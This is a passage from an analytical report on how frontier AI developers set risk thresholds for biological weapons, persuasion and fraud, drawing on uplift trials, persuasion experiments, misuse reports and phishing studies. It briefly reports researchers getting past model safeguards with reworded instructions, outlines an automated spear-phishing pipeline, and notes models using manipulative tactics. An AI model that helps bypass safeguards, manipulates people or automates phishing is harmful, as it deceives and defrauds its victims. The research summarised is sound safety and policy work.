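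The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The final product was a harmless virus of the kind used in gene therapy. The main measure of success was completing the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had made them.

Firewalls blocked the control group from all known AI tools, including AI summaries in search engines, so its conditions were similar to OpenAI's baseline of tools from 2021. The other group could use any frontier model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous biology content.

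| | With language models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption, core tasks | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and superforecasters, core tasks | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result, core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Actual result, cell growing alone | 68.8% | 55.3% |

Only four people with language models and five without completed the core tasks. The ratio *r* is therefore 0.79, but its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the group with models would have put that group ahead. Hong and colleagues calculate that if the models had doubled the odds of success, a trial of this size would have detected the effect only about 36% of the time. By a standard approximation, a trial would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%.

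The trial is more informative about the intermediate steps. Participants with models finished the cell-growing task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling the tasks in a statistical model gave an *r* of 1.42 for a typical task (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison. It suggests a modest benefit and makes a very large one unlikely, at least for these models and users.

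The participants' experience helps explain the result. Language models gave good step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often suggested wrong sequences and materials for the DNA task. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some manual skills are easier to learn by watching. By the end, people who had the models thought them less useful than they had in week two, while the control group had become more convinced that models would have helped.

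The trial also left out much of what a real attacker would have to do. The researchers provided a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants never had to join the tasks into one continuous process. But participants had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40% of those with access never uploaded a picture of their work for advice, so a determined attacker might use the models better. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents several of the companies whose models were in the trial, was one of two funders with a seat on the advisory board, but neither funder had authority over the design.

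### Precautionary classifications

Developers were already treating some of these models as potentially dangerous. In May 2025, Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards, then called ASL-3, to Claude Opus 4, saying it had not established that the model had reached the relevant weapons threshold but could no longer rule it out. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High for biology and chemistry in July, and GPT-5 in August, also as a precaution. Claude Opus 4 was available throughout the trial, and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. The trial therefore found no significant increase in completed work with models that their developers had put under extra safeguards.

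These findings are compatible because the trial tested for clear evidence that models help, while the developers wanted clear evidence that they do not. Both groups had too few successes to provide either kind of evidence.

OpenAI's High level covers models that give novices with a basic technical background meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The company's legal framework uses the same definition for the second of its three CBRN tiers. But its examples for that tier describe the quality of the model's answers, such as accurate and detailed advice that resembles a conversation with an expert. A model could give such answers long before many novices succeeded in the laboratory.

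A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can enable an expert to develop a new threat as dangerous as the worst known biological agents, or if it can carry out the whole process with laboratory equipment and no human help. Astra's Critical rating was for cybersecurity. Anthropic similarly has separate thresholds for known and novel weapons. The Hong trial tested novices on an established procedure, so it has little bearing on either company's upper level.

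Chemical weapons share these thresholds but receive less attention. OpenAI prioritizes biological tests because biological weapons could do more damage, and it uses the results as indicators for the whole category. But a model's skill in biology may be a poor guide to its skill in chemistry, and the Urbina study, which did much to draw attention to the danger, was about chemistry.

### The dispute over thin evidence

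Chemical and biological weapons head every developer's list, but sceptics can point out that the best public experiment found no significant uplift. Written tests seem to overstate how much models help in a laboratory, and the obstacles that remain are mostly physical. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1*, which takes the danger seriously, states that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a biological weapons project on its own or releasing a pathogen. The history of terrorism also gives the sceptics some support. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists and plenty of money, yet its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed fewer than 20 people.

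Defenders of the category reply that even a small increase in risk matters when the possible harm is enormous. Suppose that *n* people a year attempt a biological attack, each with a chance *p*₀ of succeeding without AI, and that a successful attack kills *H* people. A model with uplift *r* then adds this many expected deaths a year:

*n* × *p*₀ × (*r* − 1) × *H*

If there are ten attempts a year, each with a one in a thousand chance of success without the model, and each successful attack kills a million people, a model that multiplies the chance of success by 1.4 adds 4,000 expected deaths a year. If the chance without the model is one in a million instead, it adds four. All these inputs are invented except the 1.4 multiplier, which is close to the trial's pooled estimate.

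The argument from severity therefore depends heavily on *n* and *p*₀, and there is hardly any public evidence about either. Experiments like Hong's can narrow the range for *r*, but they cannot measure how many people want to attempt such an attack or how likely they are to succeed. Two people could accept every result of the trial and still differ a thousandfold in their estimates of the danger. The defenders' case is stronger because nobody can recall a contagious disease after its release, while a developer can relax a safeguard that proves unnecessary.

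The defenders also reply that the evidence is out of date. The trial's models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues themselves warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. They mention newer systems built for biology that make fewer errors in sequences and protocols, where the trial's models were weakest. This is a good reason to repeat the trial with current models, but it is not evidence that a new trial would find large uplift, since better answers would not remove the need for practice.

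Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that scientists had used Claude in five cases for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). Anthropic voluntarily blocked the conversations. Such research may also have a peaceful purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone intended harm. But they suggest that trained scientists who need help with a hard problem deserve as much attention as novices, and no public trial has measured uplift for such scientists.

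Nelson and Rose, launching a report on the subject for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, warned in *Report launch* that without a well-calibrated understanding people could overstate the threat or fail to recognise it. If developers overstate it, legitimate biologists have requests refused and testers have less time for other dangers. Britain has already put £100 million into an AI Biosecurity Lab, and OpenAI and Anthropic have committed up to £200 million more, Hindustan Times reports.

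The present evidence justifies a threshold for biological weapons, but mainly because the outcome could be so bad. The measured uplift for novices is too small and uncertain to justify one on its own. Companies also need a way to relax their precautions. A company that adds protection whenever it cannot rule out a danger will keep that protection after almost any trial, because a small trial can rarely rule anything out. Panjabi (2026), in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, calls for clear triggers for action before a crisis. Developers could also say in advance which results would let them relax protections.

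### Radiological and nuclear weapons

The label CBRN comes from military and emergency planning, where it groups weapons that call for similar protection and response. It is less useful for deciding what to test a chatbot for. The Frontier Model Forum gives one reason for including all four kinds of weapon, which is that AI could let people with few resources cause severe, widespread and irreversible harm. But its specific examples are about chemical and biological weapons, and it makes no separate case for radiological or nuclear ones.

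Nuclear weapons easily meet the requirements of severity and speed but do badly on plausibility and measurability, because of the physical barriers and secrecy that OpenAI cited in 2025. Radiological weapons, which spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, seem to fail on severity. One device would be unlikely to kill thousands of people, and the cost of evacuation and cleanup would have to be extraordinary to reach OpenAI's threshold of hundreds of billions of dollars. They are much simpler to make than nuclear weapons, but the main obstacle is again obtaining the material. OpenAI calls radiological risks "related but distinct" and prioritizes nuclear research because it expects nuclear harm to be substantially greater.

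Like OpenAI, Anthropic has narrowed its thresholds. An earlier version of its policy covered all CBRN weapons, while the July 2026 version covers only chemical and biological ones. OpenAI's legal framework still uses the full CBRN label, but defines its two upper tiers entirely by biological and chemical threats. Nuclear and radiological weapons therefore seem to have been listed because the label includes them, and developers that examined them separately have tended to drop the thresholds for them.

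## Political propaganda and persuasion: listed, removed by some, restored by others

Disinformation was the first misuse that researchers studied closely in large language models. OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, almost five years before the company had a frontier safety framework. It published only the smallest version because it worried that people would use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media, as its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains.

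*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) describes how OpenAI released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months and used the intervals to study possible harms with outside partners. Researchers at Cornell University, for example, asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing out of ten. The full model scored 6.91, and a version about a quarter of its size scored 6.07. OpenAI found minimal evidence of misuse and released the full model in November 2019.

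That finding offered little reassurance, because the public could not misuse versions that OpenAI had not yet released, and propagandists rarely announce which tools they use. But the staged release was a precursor to today's frameworks in that OpenAI held back a model because of what it could do, although it had not said beforehand what level of ability would justify this.

In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which introduced the much larger GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) listed disinformation as a possible misuse alongside spam, phishing and fraudulent essays. They also considered which attackers had the skill and resources to use a language model. Since GPT-2's release they had watched forums where people discussed such uses, and had found no successful operations. When they asked about 80 Americans to tell GPT-3's short news articles from human ones, the participants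 were right 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

People may mistake a generated article for human work without being persuaded by it. Buchanan, Lohn and colleagues (2021), of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, came closer to testing persuasion in *Truth, Lies, and Automation*. They tested GPT-3 on six tasks from real disinformation campaigns, such as rewriting a news story with a new slant, inventing conspiracy theories and writing messages to divide particular groups. In one experiment, people read five short messages that GPT-3 had written and the researchers had selected, all opposing American sanctions on China. The share of respondents who opposed sanctions doubled.

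The experiment covered few topics and measured participants' opinions right after they read the text. GPT-3 performed best when a person chose and edited its output. Buchanan and colleagues advised defenders to focus on the fake accounts that spread propaganda, because they doubted that anyone could reliably identify machine-written text. OpenAI later gave a similar argument for removing persuasion from its list.

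### Removal and return

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, tracked four categories of risk, including persuasion, and graded each from Low to Critical. A model would reach High for persuasion if its content were as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", and Critical if it could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI committed to releasing only models that scored Medium or below with safeguards in place. In August 2024, it rated GPT-4o as borderline Medium for persuasive text. The model's political messages had been more persuasive than human-written ones in three of twelve comparisons, but not overall.

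Sixteen months after the first framework, OpenAI dropped the persuasion category, mainly because it did not fit the new definition of severe harm, which counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic damage. OpenAI also argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. It mentioned its work with C2PA, a coalition that sets standards for recording where a picture or video came from, and its support for state laws on the same subject. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would otherwise rely on its usage policy, its investigations of misuse and the Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave.

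Nuclear weapons also lost their threshold in the same revision, but they became a Research Category and persuasion did not. OpenAI said it would keep studying how persuasive its models were, but the framework no longer committed it to any particular test or response.

Five months later, in September 2025, Google DeepMind did the opposite and added a Critical Capability Level for harmful manipulation. The company's definition, quoted in Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes situations. Helen King of Google DeepMind describes the level as exploratory in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (2026).

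If a model reached this level, Google DeepMind would have to judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it. The company may take into account what other public models can do, and considers the added risk likely to be low if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. This allowance could matter greatly for persuasion, because models from several developers are already highly persuasive. Google DeepMind added lower, "tracked" levels in April 2026, but not for manipulation.

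Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice must always treat four risks as systemic, including harmful manipulation, according to a comparison of company frameworks by the Future of Life Institute. They therefore cannot drop the category because of their own severity criteria, and they must also describe how the harm might come about. According to the same comparison, Anthropic had considered including persuasion in its own policy but decided, after consulting experts, that the capability was not yet well enough understood.

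OpenAI listed manipulation among its published risks again in May 2026, in its legally required Frontier Governance Framework. Andrew Maynard's paper *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, published by Future of Being Human, finds little evidence that the danger had suddenly grown in the meantime. Maynard attributes the return to regulators, who had begun to influence which risks companies name. He argues that companies' own frameworks tend to keep risks that are measurable, severe, easy to audit, and not too competitively damaging to include.

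The timing supports his explanation, but the legal requirement has changed which risks OpenAI names more than which ones it tests. OpenAI says it currently estimates the severity and probability of harm only for the other three risks.

As of late 2026, Google DeepMind is still the only one of the seven developers compared earlier that has a threshold for manipulation. Governments also study persuasion, but they don't attach a threshold to the results. Five of the eight researchers behind the largest recent comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders are affiliated with Britain's AI Security Institute.

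### How researchers measure persuasion

In a typical experiment, participants state how far they agree with a claim on a scale from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns each of them to a persuasive conversation or to a control conversation on a neutral subject, and afterwards they rate the claim again. The basic measure is

effect = average final agreement after persuasion − average final agreement in the control group

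Researchers usually adjust the result for people's initial views. The control group matters because some people change their answers just from being asked twice. An effect of ten points means average agreement ended ten points higher than it otherwise would have. It does not mean that 10% of people changed sides, since many may have moved a little without crossing the middle of the scale.

Manipulation is harder to measure than persuasion because it depends on how the persuader changes someone's mind. King separates rational persuasion, which uses facts to help people act in their own interests, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive weaknesses to trick them. Google DeepMind ran nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Some participants saw material that involved no AI, while others talked to a model that either had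 or hadn't been explicitly told to manipulate them. The studies measured how often the model used manipulative tactics and whether it succeeded.

The models used such tactics most often when the researchers told them to. They had the least success with health topics, such as which dietary supplements people preferred, and success in one field did not predict success in another. A single threshold is therefore harder to justify, because a developer that tested only investment advice could not assume the same score applied to voting. King also warns that results from the laboratory may not predict behaviour outside it.

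### AI against debaters and fundraisers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled people who had strong reasons to win. Its four experiments involved 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The first three measured opinions on ten British policy questions, using models that included GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. A typical conversation in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes.

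The human persuaders ranged from ordinary survey workers to 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy positions they expected to argue best, did about eight hours of paid research, and could win prizes of up to £1,000. Another group was made up of the best performers from a tournament in which 1,154 people competed to change strangers' minds. The table gives each group's effect in points and AI's additional effect.

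| Human persuaders | Effect against control | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more factual claims, but their results improved so little that it could have been chance. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each persuader's effect in the first two experiments, and nobody's estimate exceeded the AI's average.

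Speed and volume seem to explain most of the advantage. The models wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also reduced checkable factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across the groups, the average number of claims correlated closely with persuasiveness.

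False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and how strongly participants suspected their partner of making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what it told them was false. These are correlations, so they do not prove that each additional claim changes minds. The speed limit is stronger evidence because the researchers imposed it at random, but it changed the length and timing of the messages as well as the number of claims.

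The fourth experiment tested behaviour by giving participants a £1 bonus, any part of which they could donate to the charity Save the Children. They first talked to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the model increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. This is better evidence than a survey answer because participants gave up real money, although giving away part of an unexpected pound is easier than changing one's vote. The canvassers also had to type, so they couldn't use their voices or physical presence.

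Most of the effect on opinions later disappeared. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, and 2,782 people from the first three experiments rated the same claims five to ten months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4 and was no longer detectable. Neither the model nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating four and a half months later.

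### From changed opinions to severe harm

These experiments measure persuasion more directly than most biology tests measure weapons uplift, because changing real people's minds is the ability in question. But OpenAI's measurability criterion requires tests that closely track the potential for severe harm. A large effect in a conversation shows what a model can do to one willing listener, while harm to a society also depends on many other factors.

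It depends first on how many people the model reaches. Suppose that two opposing campaigns use equally persuasive AI. Let *d* be the part of each conversation's effect that remains on voting day, *q*₁ the share of voters who talk to the first campaign's AI, and *q*₂ the share who talk to the second's. If the effects simply add up, average opinion moves towards the first campaign by

*d* × (*q*₁ − *q*₂)

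If only the first campaign uses AI and all its conversations take place just before the vote, *d* might be 12.9, and the campaign would need to talk to about 8% of voters to move average opinion by one point. If the conversations take place five to ten months earlier, *d* is about 1.9 and the campaign would need to talk to about 53% of them. In a country with 50 million voters, that means roughly 4 million conversations in the first case and 26 million in the second.

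Software can easily write that much text, but a campaign would struggle to find millions of people willing to chat with it for 14 minutes. The participants in these experiments had signed up for paid studies. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that platforms also control access to their users, and that how often people see a message may matter more than how persuasive it is. People also tend to hold on to their party more firmly than to their opinion on a single policy, so the calculation probably overstates the effect on an election.

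The formula also implies that opposing campaigns cancel out if they reach the same share of voters, however persuasive the AI is. But opponents may not have equal access to the best models, or may not notice a covert campaign in time to answer it. Biological weapons have no equivalent to counter-messaging, since a second attacker's pathogen does not undo the damage done by the first.

Even with a reliable estimate of the change in opinion, a developer would have no threshold to apply, because nobody has agreed how much political influence counts as severe harm. A stolen election may cause no deaths or measurable financial loss. A small shift can decide a close vote but not a lopsided one, so the same model would be dangerous in one country and harmless in another. Honest campaigns also try to produce the same change in opinion. To call the change harmful, a developer has to judge whether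 the persuader deceived people or concealed who was behind the messages, which a test of persuasive power cannot show.

Hackenburg and colleagues told their models to persuade people by providing information, which would often count as rational persuasion under King's definition, so their results are not direct evidence that models have reached a level of harmful manipulation. However, the results show that the distinction between persuasion and manipulation offers little protection in practice, because a model can supply false information in the same apparently reasonable conversation and be almost as persuasive.

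A developer could avoid some of these problems by comparing models with people, as OpenAI's first framework did. "More persuasive than an elite debater" is the kind of measurable capability the EU Code requires for its tiers. But models that have been on sale for months or years have passed that level in text conversations, and the experiments do not show that severe harm begins at that level.

### Influence operations that developers have caught

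OpenAI and Anthropic also have evidence from their own customers. In *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024), OpenAI reported closing the accounts of five campaigns that had used its models. Two came from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one from a commercial company in Israel. The operators used the models to write and translate posts, and to reply to their own posts so that their accounts looked busy. None of the campaigns scored above two on a six-point scale of impact, and OpenAI saw no sign that its models had meaningfully enlarged their audiences.

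Later cases went somewhat further. In February 2025, OpenAI reported that a group probably based in China had used its models to write Spanish-language articles critical of the United States, and that established Latin American news sites had published some of them. Two months later, Anthropic's *Operating Multi-Client Influence Networks* (2025) described a business that ran more than 100 fake political accounts for paying clients. The operators used Claude to write posts and to decide when each account should like, share or comment on other users' posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real users, but nothing they posted went viral.

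These campaigns' tactics look much like the 2018 report's predictions about software that runs accounts posing as voters. Their small audiences suggest that distribution was still the main obstacle, as Buchanan and colleagues had expected. But developers can report only the operations they detect, which leaves out any that use open-weight models, and the most skilful propagandists are the least likely to be detected.

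The cases have limited bearing on the persuasion experiments because the operators mostly broadcast short posts, while the experiments tested long conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns and covert operations now use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. If that becomes common, the modest results of operations in 2024 and 2025 will be a poor guide to what such conversations can achieve.

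### Whether OpenAI removed persuasion too early

The removal drew criticism at once. Shyam Krishna of the research organisation RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to be moving away from treating persuasion as a core risk, perhaps to address it as a matter for society and regulators. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument "entirely unpersuasive". He also queried o3, an OpenAI model, and got a recommendation to reinstate the category.

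OpenAI has a good case for monitoring after release. Coordinated accounts, hidden sponsors and repeated themes distinguish an influence operation from ordinary political writing, and none of these exists until someone uses the model. A test before release would show that the model can write a convincing article about sanctions, but any useful model can do that. The effects of persuasion also fade, which supports OpenAI's case because its criteria favour harms that people feel immediately or cannot remedy.

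But a shift in opinion can have lasting consequences even if it fades. A government that wins an election through a covert campaign stays in office after voters' views have drifted back, and a referendum may bind a country for decades. In such cases the effect on voting day is what matters, and it could be near the 12.9 points measured straight after a conversation. OpenAI's fifth criterion could cover such a result, though the company's definition of severe harm usually would not.

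Some of OpenAI's alternatives also fit the newer evidence poorly. Records of where images and video came from help against forgeries but not against persuasive conversation. Labels on AI-written text may not help much either, since research cited by Hackenburg and colleagues found that labelling messages did not make them less persuasive. A usage policy restricts customers but not the developer, and Hackenburg and colleagues warn that the companies that build the most persuasive models could gain influence by deciding which positions those models will argue for.

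A debating champion is not quite a "country-wide change agent", but a model that outperforms champions and professional fundraisers is well above the borderline Medium rating that GPT-4o received in 2024. Under its first framework, OpenAI would probably have had to explain publicly by now why such a model was still below High, or add safeguards before releasing it. Maynard argues that OpenAI's responses to persuasion since it replaced the category are real but discretionary, with no published thresholds or advance commitments.

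On the evidence so far, OpenAI had reason to doubt that persuasion belonged on a list of catastrophic risks with biological weapons, but much less reason to stop committing to test for it. Persuasion would have made a better Research Category than nuclear weapons because it has established experimental methods and an unresolved threat model. OpenAI could then have published comparable results for each new model without first deciding how much influence over an election amounts to a catastrophe.

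## Impersonation, phishing and fraud: ranked highest in 2019, without a threshold today

Fraud uses persuasion to take people's money, and its effects are easier to count than a shift in political opinion. In 2019 the UCL workshop ranked audio and video impersonation as the most concerning AI crime and put tailored phishing in the same top group. Criminals now use AI for both, but no leading developer has made fraud a separate domain in its frontier safety framework.

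### How common AI-assisted fraud and impersonation are

Some of the most detailed official figures come from the United States, where the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center collects reports from victims. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) was the first to count AI-related complaints separately. It recorded 22,364 of them in 2025 (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of the $20.9 billion total).

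| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All reported losses | AI-related share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence scams | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | $10 million | $216 million | 4.8% |

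In investment scams, criminals use chatbots to produce thousands of differently worded conversations, and show fake videos of celebrities or executives recommending an investment. In business email compromise, they pose as a manager or supplier to redirect a company's payment. Scams that imitate a relative in distress, often with a cloned voice, cost victims a little over $5 million.

The true losses are probably higher, since the FBI believes that many victims do not realise AI was involved. But the total may also include some losses that AI did not cause, because the label covers any complaint with AI-related information. That could include an ordinary swindle that advertised a fake AI trading program. Complaints also cannot show how much victims would have lost if the criminals had not used AI.

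Data from other countries are no better. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of general-purpose AI, finds that reported incidents are rising but systematic statistics are lacking, partly because victims and institutions are embarrassed to report them. The evidence on how convincing the fakes have become is better. In one study the review cites, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker 80% of the time. In another, people who had talked to GPT-4o for five minutes mistook its text for a human's 77% of the time.

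Financial losses are a poor measure of sexual deepfakes, which mostly target women and girls. In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% said that someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent. *Position* (2026), a conference paper on AI-generated child sexual abuse material, cites an American survey in which 1 in 17 teenagers aged 13 to 17 reported being victims of deepfake nudes. People can report only the images they know about, so these figures may also be too low.

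### Experiments with AI-written phishing

Researchers can test tailored phishing by sending people harmless emails and counting how many click on a link. In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 people around universities who expected marketing emails, and assigned them to four groups. For two groups, an AI agent compiled a profile of each person by searching the web, and the profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. A language model then used the profiles to write the emails, with human help in one of the two groups.

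Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, ran a much larger experiment as part of a university's security training. Starting with only email addresses, their software entered each one into a search engine, read the first five results, summarised what it found about the person and wrote an email.

| Type of email | Clicks, Heiding and colleagues (101 people) | Clicks, Czybik and colleagues (about 7,700 people) |
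|---|---|---|
| Generic | 12% | 3.9% |
| Tailored by people | 54% | 24.2% |
| Tailored by AI | 54% | 10.0% |
| Tailored by AI with human help | 56% | Not tested |

AI seems to match human experts in the smaller experiment, but the comparison is uneven. According to an earlier version of the study, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), the experts wrote one email for their whole group of about 25 people. The AI wrote a different one for each person. The groups were also so small that each click rate could be wrong by about 20 percentage points. In the larger experiment, people tailored their emails to individuals and got more than twice as many clicks as the software.

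The software was far cheaper, however. Czybik and colleagues put its cost at about $0.03 per email, so at a click rate of 10% each click cost about $0.30. If a person paid $20 an hour needs half an hour to research and write one email, each click costs about $41, even at the higher click rate of 24.2%. The 2018 Malicious Use report predicted this advantage, arguing that cheap tailoring would make many more people worth attacking. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make large campaigns up to 50 times as profitable. Neither experiment measured whether clicks led to losses, so any such estimate depends on assumptions about what happens after a click.

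Language models can also detect phishing. In Heiding's study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet caught 97.25% of 363 phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the 18 legitimate ones. Eighteen emails are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a filter that wrongly flagged one legitimate email in ten would have about a 15% chance of flagging none in a sample of 18.

University researchers still measure this ability. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), participants rated the realism of AI-written emails at 4.17 on average, compared with 3.77 for a set of existing phishing emails. These ratings are opinions, which are weaker evidence than whether people click.

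Developers have published less. Meta tested its Llama 3 models on spear phishing in 2024, but the victim was another language model. The closest government work is the donation experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, but the charity was real and nobody was deceived about it.

### What developers find among their own customers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish reports on people they have caught misusing their models. In August 2025, Anthropic described a criminal who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. It also described North Korean workers who used Claude to get remote jobs at American companies under false identities, and a romance-scam service on the messaging app Telegram. OpenAI's June 2025 cases included fake job applications, influence operations, hacking, and a scam that promised money for simple online tasks. Google's January 2025 report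 focused on state-backed groups, which used its Gemini models mainly for research, translation and coding.

Most of these customers used a chatbot to do familiar work faster. The cases resemble the lists of 2018 to 2021 more than they resemble the current frameworks, since many involve fraud or propaganda and few involve biological weapons. But they don't show how common each kind of misuse is. Developers choose which cases to publish, and they rarely say how many accounts they closed for each kind or how much money victims lost.

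Each developer also sees only its own customers. Czybik and colleagues ran open-weight models on their own computers, so a criminal who copied their method would not appear in any developer's records. Other criminals might write a script with one company's chatbot and clone a voice with another company's software, so each company would have only part of the evidence. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to commit them. Outsiders cannot check this estimate, and even if it is right, the scams could do more damage than the warnings prevent.

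In interviews for *How Generative AI Empowers Attackers and Defenders Across the Trust & Safety Landscape* (2026), staff who handle abuse on online platforms described harmful content as "exploding in volume" and said their teams were short of resources. Their accounts support the view that AI has increased the amount of abuse, though interviews cannot establish by how much.

### How a large total becomes a small risk

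Suppose that criminals use AI to take $10,000 from each of three million people in a year. The figures are invented, but the total of $30 billion falls within the "tens of billions" of dollars that the Frontier Model Forum gives as a mark of catastrophe. A developer that asks how much its own model adds could arrive at a far smaller number:

1. Half the victims would have lost the same money to criminals with older tools, which leaves $15 billion that AI added.
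2. The criminals divide their work equally among five models, so each model accounts for $3 billion of the added losses.
3. If one model refused to help, 90% of the criminals who use it would switch to another. The refusal would therefore prevent only $300 million in losses.

Each step is reasonable, but all five developers can follow them and conclude that their own model adds little, even though together the models have added $15 billion. A rule that applied to all five would prevent more than any one developer could, at least until criminals turned to open-weight models.

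Rules that apply only to single events exclude the same losses more directly. OpenAI's legal framework defines systemic risk to include more than $1 billion of damage in one incident, which is 100,000 times what each victim loses in the example. A regulator could treat a whole campaign as one incident, but all the AI-related losses that Americans reported for 2025 would still total less than $1 billion. Unless most such losses go unreported, they would have to grow more than thirtyfold to match the example. By contrast, the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to all internet crime already comes from about a million complaints, with an average loss of $20,699.

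Whether fraud counts as "net new" depends on the baseline. One more chatbot adds little to a phishing campaign when free open-weight models are already available. Some criminals also avoid paying for labour in other ways. The FBI reports that gangs in Southeast Asia force victims of human trafficking to run cryptocurrency scams. But OpenAI's baseline is the tools of 2021, and none of them could research thousands of strangers and write to each one for three cents. Under OpenAI's criteria, severity and speed are therefore better reasons than novelty for leaving fraud out. Even the $30 billion in the example is well below the hundreds of billions that OpenAI requires, and banks can sometimes recover a payment.

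Meta has come closest to including losses that build up over many victims. Its 2025 framework listed widespread economic damage from long-running, large-scale scams among the outcomes in its cybersecurity domain. It reserved its strictest level for a model that would uniquely enable such an outcome, which is hard to establish when criminals can choose among several models. Still, Meta's wording shows that a framework can describe this kind of harm.

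Sexual deepfakes fail the entry rules for a different reason, which is that OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives them almost no weight. They meet the irreversibility requirement better than most fraud does because, as *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) points out, abusers can regenerate an image and repost it after a platform removes it. Sexual images of children are also unusually hard to test for. The law generally forbids anyone to make or keep them, so a developer cannot ask its model to produce them and count the results. *Position* calls such restrictions ethical and necessary, but notes that they complicate research on safeguards.

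### Usage policies, police work and new laws

The category is therefore left to usage policies and law. Developers forbid customers to use their models for fraud, deceptive impersonation or non-consensual sexual images of real people. These rules are easy to evade. Heiding and colleagues got past the models' safeguards with simple changes to their instructions, and the models never refused to research a target. Newer models may refuse more often, but a request to find out where someone works is usually innocent, and a model may be unable to tell when it is not.

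Fraud is illegal whether or not the criminal uses AI, and investigators can trace the payments without knowing which model wrote the messages. The FBI says that Operation Level Up, its campaign against cryptocurrency investment scams, has reduced potential losses by more than $500 million since 2024. Employers can also make their staff harder to deceive. Czybik and colleagues recommend publishing less personal information that anyone can link to an email address, and including personalised attacks in security training. Warning labels help less. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, people recognised 10.7% of AI-generated videos without labels and only 21.6% with them.

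Legislators have treated sexual deepfakes as a separate problem. The US Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. No capability threshold could give victims this remedy. But a victim must find and report the image before the deadline starts, and she may have to do so repeatedly.

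### Whether the frameworks neglect present harm

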